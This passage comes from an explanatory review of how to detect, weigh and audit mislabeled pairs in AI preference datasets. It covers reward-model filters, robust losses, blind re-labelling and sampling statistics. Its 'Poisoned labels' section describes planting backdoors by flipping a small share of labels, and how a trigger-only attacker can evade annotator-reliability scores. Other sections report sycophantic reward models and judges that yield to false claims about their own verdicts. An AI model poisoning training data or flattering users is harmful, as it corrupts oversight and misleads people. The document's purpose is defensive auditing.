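This result depends on the filter, which appears to remove pairs whose two responses have similar rewards, regardless of which response is labelled as better. Random flips are equally common among pairs with similar rewards and pairs with very different ones, so removing the similar pairs leaves the error rate unchanged. A filter that compared each label with the reward model's ranking would have found every flip, because the experiment defined the correct labels by that ranking. The experiment therefore does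 not show that detectors based on disagreement fail on random errors.

Later studies have continued to add errors deliberately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) randomly swaps the responses in up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flips up to 40% of the labels. As with images, results from added errors may not hold for the mistakes that people make.

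*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real preference noise depends on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. It used cleanlab to flag suspect labels, which made up 6.09% of UltraFeedback and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF. If the true error rate in PKU-SafeRLHF is close to 1.44%, correcting errors can hardly explain why majority removal raised the reward so much on that dataset.

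### Are the rejected pairs wrong or just difficult?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, remove pairs they consider too difficult for the model. They rank the pairs by average loss, using two-fold cross-validation with three random splits, and interpret a high loss as a sign of difficulty. A label-error detector could use the same ranking to find mislabeled pairs.

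They trained only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. The method tends to produce longer answers, and the gains were smaller after a correction for length. The corrected win rates rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama.

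These results seem to conflict with PrefCleanBench, where removing the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest reward gaps always reduced the average reward. The two filters are similar, although Yeh and Li calculated the gaps with models trained on the whole dataset. The difference in evaluation measures may matter more. When GPT-4o judged the same filtered models, their win-tie rates were 58% to 68%, so language-model judges may give credit for something in the models' answers that the scoring reward model does not.

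Two findings support the view that the pairs are difficult. Flipping the preference labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, carefully curated dataset did not prevent the loss of performance. In a separate test, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model, which suggests that larger models can learn from some pairs that harm smaller ones.

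The failure of the flipping test suggests that most of the hard pairs had correct labels, but many could still have been mislabeled. If 40% of the flipped labels had been wrong, flipping would have corrected those and made the other 60% wrong.

### Choosing pairs from several datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to select preference pairs from five open datasets. The model's scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them. The first selection required a clear prompt, a label that matched the model's scores and a fairly high score for the preferred response. It contained 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets.

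With this selection, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.16 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 53.96 with TuluDPO. It did worse on coding and on following precise instructions, because the filters had removed many useful examples. Djuhera and colleagues then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 others, some with less well-written prompts. Llama's average rose to 56.04, and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 62.05, compared with 59.56 with TuluDPO.

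Many of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the gains do not depend on another reward model's scores. But the new mixture also changes which tasks the model is trained on and adds data from four more datasets. The results therefore show that careful selection can help, but not how much of the gain came from removing wrong labels.

### Losses that allow for errors

Developers can also keep every pair and change the training loss. Robust DPO, or rDPO, assumes that each label has the same known probability ε of being reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as:

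robust loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded order − ε × loss for the reverse order) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the normal loss for a pair is 0.20 in the correct order and 1.70 in the reverse order, and ε is 20%. If the label is correct, the robust loss is (0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 1.70)/0.6, or −0.30. If it is reversed, the robust loss is 2.20. With four correct labels for every reversed one, the robust loss averages 0.20, which is the normal loss for the correct order. The errors therefore cancel out on average, although individual losses vary more. At ε = 50%, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero.

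In the earlier case, where 70% of people preferred response A and nobody made a mistake, setting ε to 20% would train the model as if 83% preferred it, since (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Setting ε to 30% would treat the whole minority as mistaken.

Newer methods do not assume a single error rate for all labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* trains a classifier to estimate how likely each label is to be reversed. Cao and colleagues weight each label by the estimated probability that it is right, and report gains of up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) compares its method with one that needs a small set of trusted pairs. It built that set by flipping any label that three language models unanimously rejected, so here too models partly determined which labels counted as correct.

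In PrefCleanBench, rDPO did not remove the need for cleaning. Without cleaning, its average reward was lower than that of ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's data. Majority removal raised rDPO's average reward on every dataset, but never to the level of ordinary DPO on uncleaned data. Label smoothing, a simpler method that trains on a mixture of the recorded and reversed labels, had little effect in experiments by Gao, Li and colleagues. It changed the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.5% to 12.7% for Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 14.8% for Llama 3 8B.

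## How should a human feedback dataset be audited?

Robust losses require an estimate of the error rate, and filtering the data requires knowing how many of the flagged pairs are mislabeled. Reward gaps alone provide neither, because a negative gap can come from a labeling mistake, a minority preference or a flaw in the reward model. An audit estimates both by having people re-label a sample of pairs. The evidence from images, text and preference data supports six steps: write the criteria, score the pairs, sample both flagged and unflagged ones, re-label them blind, sort the results, and only then change the data.

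### Why accuracy is a poor alarm

A reward model can predict held-out choices almost as well as before even when many of its training labels are wrong, so steady accuracy doesn't show that an audit is unnecessary. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed random labels in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, in addition to the errors already there, and trained two small reward models on the result. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3-base fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%. Its average reward gap on the test pairs halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed, while the larger Gemma-2-2B's gap halved at 32.6%.

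Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A model that fits their choices scores A higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If 20% of the labels are then reversed by accident, 68% still favour A, and the gap between the scores falls to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The gap almost halves, but accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which response scores higher, and that is still A.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many predictions change, because the changes can cancel out. When trained with 10% of the labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower, so about 6.1% of the pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

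A rising reward doesn't reliably reveal label errors either. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then scored the chosen answers with the model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were reversed, the corrupted model's picks scored no better than random ones, but its own scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

Systematic errors may be even harder to notice. Wu left the test labels unchanged, but a real test set usually comes from the same annotators as the training set. If those annotators share a bad habit, a reward model that learns it will predict the test labels more accurately. Some faults are found only when someone reads the data. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that nobody noticed for months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the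 examples.

### Criteria before scores

An auditor needs written criteria to decide which labels are wrong. For preference pairs, the criteria should specify whether accuracy outweighs friendliness, when extra length counts as an advantage, and what to do if both responses are bad. Writing the criteria before looking at any flags prevents the auditor from adjusting them to match the detector's output.

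Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each annotator may be consistent, so asking them the same question again will not reveal the difference. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear guidelines, which better instructions can reduce, from disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experience, which researchers should record.

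Clear criteria also help automatic judges. Liu and colleagues, who developed the Skywork reward models, found that language models labelled pairs better when given a written statement of the preference that applied to each pair.

### More than one kind of model

Reward models trained on part of the dataset can reveal isolated labeling mistakes through the gap between their scores for the two responses in a held-out pair. Models trained on other data may catch some of the errors that annotators share. An auditor can flag a pair if either kind of model makes a prediction that strongly contradicts the label, and record which kind did so.

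An auditor with access to many outside models can also check whether stronger models agree with a label more often than weaker ones, as they should if the label is right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark questions, many of them preference comparisons. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted one curve in which agreement with the label rises towards 100% with ability and another in which it falls towards zero, then flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. GPT-5.4, after reading several strong models' judgements, classified 95% of the top 200 flagged labels as wrong. Errors that these models share would inflate that figure.

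An auditor should check whether an outside model was trained on the labels it will judge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B would have been a poor choice for an audit because it agreed with 78% of the labels that the method had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have optimised it too closely for them.

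### The sample and the estimate

Suppose the models flag 10,000 of 100,000 pairs, and reviewers re-label random samples from the flagged and unflagged groups.

| Group | Pairs | Re-checked | Found wrong | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 400 | 200 (50%) | 5,000 |
| Unflagged | 90,000 | 600 | 30 (5%) | 4,500 |

The two error rates have to be weighted by the size of their groups:

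error rate = 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

The estimate is 9.5%. Dividing the 230 errors found by the 1,000 pairs checked would give 23%, which is far too high because the sample contains four times as many flagged pairs as the dataset would supply by chance. The standard error is:

√(0.1² × 0.50 × 0.50/400 + 0.9² × 0.05 × 0.95/600) = 0.0084

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.6 percentage points. The detector found 5,000 of an estimated 9,500 errors, so its recall is 53%, give or take about 9 points. Checking more unflagged examples would improve the error rate estimate most, because roughly nine tenths of its variance comes from the unflagged sample.

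An auditor who checked only flagged pairs would learn that the detector's precision was about 50%, but not how many errors it had missed. The flagged sample would look the same whether none or 10% of the unflagged labels were wrong. In the first case, the overall error rate would be 5% and the recall 100%. In the second, the error rate would be 14% and the recall 36%.

Even a detector with high precision can miss many errors. Land and Bikel flagged 874 of 19,164 questions, and 81% of the flagged questions had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of the rest. About 550 unflagged questions therefore had wrong or subjective labels too, so the flagged questions included only about 56% of all such labels.

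As in the blood-smear check, a sample of unflagged examples also shows whether flagged examples are more likely to contain errors. Song and colleagues searched HelpSteer2 for top-rated answers that shared a fault with a similar low-rated answer. Gemini confirmed the fault in 18 of 70 flagged cases and in 4 of 70 unflagged ones. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two datasets of sentences translated into logic, recommends a small calibration sample whenever someone applies its flagging method to new data or a new model.

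### Re-labelling blind

Several people should judge each sampled pair. They should see both responses in random order, without the old label, the model's scores or any sign of whether the pair was flagged.

Suggested labels swayed people in the tests by Penquitt and colleagues, and a model's suggestions can have a large effect too. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label quotes from community conversations by theme. Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When workers saw GPT-4's labels first, this rose to 81–87%, and they worked no faster. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when measured against these influenced labels. An audit that showed reviewers a detector's suggestions first would inflate the measured accuracy of almost any detector.

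People can also fail to notice that a recorded choice is not their own. In another experiment by Wu, 50 crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected response as the worker's choice, and the worker had to explain why they had chosen it. The workers did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One worker had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

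In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation matched the response the person had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either one. Only 42 explanations clearly drew on the swapped response, so the result does not mean that 91% of the preferences were arbitrary. The page also showed one response at a time, while many annotation tools display both. Still, the experiment shows that asking people to confirm a recorded choice is a weak check. Reviewers need to choose again with both responses in front of them, and an explanation is weak evidence if they wrote it after seeing the label.

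Language-model judges should also not see an earlier verdict before they judge. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first answer contained only a choice, without reasoning. In another test, Wu correctly stated each model's choice but said that the other response was much better. The median model then changed its answer in 91.4% of cases.

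Repeated checks of the same label add little if the judges share a bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of an annotator who wrongly prefers the longer response and judges who approve the choice because they also favour length. Suppose 80 of 100 labels are right and always pass inspection. Of the 20 wrong ones, 10 match the judges' shared bias and always pass, while the other 10 each have a 10% chance of passing. On average, a wrong label then has a 55% chance of passing one inspection. If five inspections were independent, only about 1% of the labels that passed them all would be wrong. The true share is 11%, because the 10 errors that match the shared bias pass every time.

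Yang and colleagues prove that a new label can sometimes resolve this uncertainty when further inspections cannot. The new label won't help if the reviewer shares the original annotators' bias, so reviewers should differ from those annotators in ways that matter for the task.

Reviewers can see earlier work once they have recorded their own choice. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translation reviewers saw earlier error markings, including false ones that researchers had planted. They removed most of the false markings, although a minority of reviewers often accepted them. The review also improved the markings overall. A second round of a preference audit could therefore show reviewers the old label and each other's reasons, to settle cases where someone may have overlooked a fact.

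### Errors, contested pairs and close calls

Reviewers should be able to call a pair a tie or say that both responses are bad. As *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) explains, forced choices can hide ties, so disagreement alone does not show that people have lasting differences in preference. With five reviewers, an auditor might count a label as an error if at least four choose the response the label rejected, as too close to call if most choose a tie, and as contested if reviewers have clear but opposing preferences. Pairs with two bad responses need a separate count, but for simplicity the invented results below contain none.

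| Outcome | Flagged sample (400) | Unflagged sample (600) | Estimated share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 200 | 30 | 9.5% |
| Contested | 80 | 60 | 11.0% |
| Too close to call | 60 | 90 | 15.0% |
| Label confirmed | 60 | 420 | 64.5% |

A single reviewer who had to pick a winner would probably have contradicted about half of the labels in the middle two rows, raising the apparent error rate to 22.5%. If that reviewer erred 5% of the time, their mistakes alone could produce all 30 apparent errors in the unflagged sample.

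Showing reviewers some pairs twice, with the order of the responses reversed, helps interpret the middle rows. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or down-weighting answers where people have no real preference, and improving the question where answers depend on what people happen to notice. Stable differences between people are real preferences and should stay in the data.

### When people correct a model's habit

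A detector can be especially harmful when it shares a fault that annotators are trying to correct. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each contain a correct but cautious answer and a confident false one. Annotators choose the correct answer in 900 pairs. The reward model prefers the false answer 40% of the time, whatever the annotator chose. If it flags every label it disagrees with, it flags 360 correct labels and 60 of the 100 wrong ones, a precision of 14%. Flipping every flagged label would raise the number of errors from 100 to 400, and a model trained on the flipped labels would prefer confident false answers more often.

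Current reward models have such biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. Adding an expression of doubt to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases, counting only questions they got right without the suggestion. The older DeBERTa-based model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Adding a second reward model may therefore replace one bias with its opposite.

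In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote responses to change one feature at a time, such as length, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Language-model judges preferred the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models preferred flattery about as often as people did, but favoured vague answers and jargon much more.

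An auditor can use similar rewrites to find a detector's biases before trusting its flags. The auditor can also compare flag rates for labels that favour the more flattering response and labels that favour the less flattering one. If the detector flags 5% of the former but 30% of the latter, reviewers should re-label a sample of the flagged examples from each group. If they uphold most flags on labels that favour the more flattering response but reject most flags on the others, the detector is probably mistaking a preference for less flattering responses for label error.

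Blind reviewers can share the original raters' habit of favouring responses that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters have this habit, the learned reward will favour those responses too. Reviewers therefore need time and sources to check factual claims, because a majority vote on which response sounds better could approve the same falsehood.

### Scores for individual annotators

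When annotators' labels overlap, an auditor can estimate how reliable each person is. CROWDLAB, one of the methods in the cleanlab package, does this with help from a classifier. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, define the score as:

annotator score = w × Q + (1 − w) × A

Here A is how often the annotator agrees with the consensus on examples that other people also labelled. Q is the average probability that the annotator's labels are right, where each probability is a weighted average of the classifier's prediction and everyone's labels. The weight w depends on how accurate the classifier seems compared with the annotators.

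Suppose two people choose response A and one chooses B, but the classifier gives A a probability of only 0.3. The method estimates that a typical annotator matches the majority 80% of the time, so it counts each vote as a probability of 0.8 for the chosen response. If each person has a weight of 0.5 and the classifier 0.69, the combined probability of A is:

(0.69 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.69 + 1.5) = 0.51

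The classifier has almost overturned a two-to-one majority. If it did so because it favors flattering responses, annotators who aren't swayed by flattery will get lower scores. Goh and colleagues found that CROWDLAB generally outperformed older methods, but they tested it on CIFAR-10 images, which have known classes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also estimates annotators' reliability. Like the method of Cao and colleagues, it assumes that each comparison has one true preference, so annotators with unusual tastes can be treated as careless.

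An annotator's low scores are therefore a reason to re-check some of their labels, not to delete them all. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) have to choose between removing single items and removing everything from one annotator. Removing all of an annotator's labels can also change which views the data represent, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with harm ratings.

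### Poisoned labels

Some wrong labels may be deliberate. An attacker who contributes preference data can try to plant a *backdoor*, which makes the trained model behave harmfully when a prompt contains a particular trigger. According to *SAFER* (2025), researchers showed in 2024 that poisoning 0.5% of the data could be enough to plant a backdoor, and that flipping 0.3% of the labels could manipulate a model if the attacker chose them carefully. Most of this research demonstrated attacks rather than ways to detect them.

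Random sampling offers little protection against a small number of deliberately planted wrong labels. If 0.3% of the labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs were planted, there would be 300 of them. A random sample of 600 pairs would contain about two on average and none about 16% of the time. Reviewers would probably mistake those two for ordinary slips. Models may miss them too, because a model can learn a consistent link between a trigger and a preference. An auditor should therefore also look for wrong labels that cluster around one contributor, phrase or upload date.

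Some methods can identify annotators who consistently reverse their labels. They multiply the reward gap by a number β for each person:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β × (r(a) − r(b)))

When two responses differ in reward by 1.5, an annotator with competence β = 1 chooses the higher-reward response 82% of the time. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 chooses the higher-reward response only 18% of the time. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates rewards and annotators' competence together. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that in models of this kind, reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The auditor therefore needs outside information, such as a few trusted comparisons, to tell which group is reversing its labels. An attacker who labels honestly except when a trigger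 appears will still have a high β.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of deliberately flipped labels. These methods could reduce the damage from poisoned labels that an audit misses.

### Treatment and disclosure

The shares in the flagged sample also apply to the 9,600 flagged pairs that nobody re-checked. Flipping all of their labels would fix about 4,800 errors, create about 1,440, and reverse the recorded preference in about 1,920 contested pairs. About 5,900 of the 100,000 labels (5.9%) would then be wrong. Removing every flagged pair instead would leave 4,500 errors among 90,000 pairs (5%). Reviewers can correct the errors they have confirmed, keep contested pairs with the full split of votes, and mark close calls as ties. Song and colleagues also exempt unusual prompts from deletion,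 meaning those that are rarely among the nearest neighbours of other prompts.

After any change to the dataset, auditors should check a new sample for side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses made rewards depend less on length but lowered accuracy. Balancing also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had good reason to want a longer answer.

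Outsiders can seldom check any of this for leading models because, as Djuhera and colleagues note, most of the models' developers do not disclose their preference pairs. Liu and colleagues disclose more about the Skywork data. They describe a set of human-verified comparisons, report how often different labelling methods agree with it, and acknowledge that some pairs were too ambiguous even for trained annotators. One obstacle to better checks is limited resources, which seven of the practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* said kept them from regularly using experts. But developers who have done an audit could publish the criteria, how many flagged and unflagged pairs they re-checked, and the results for each group without releasing the pairs.
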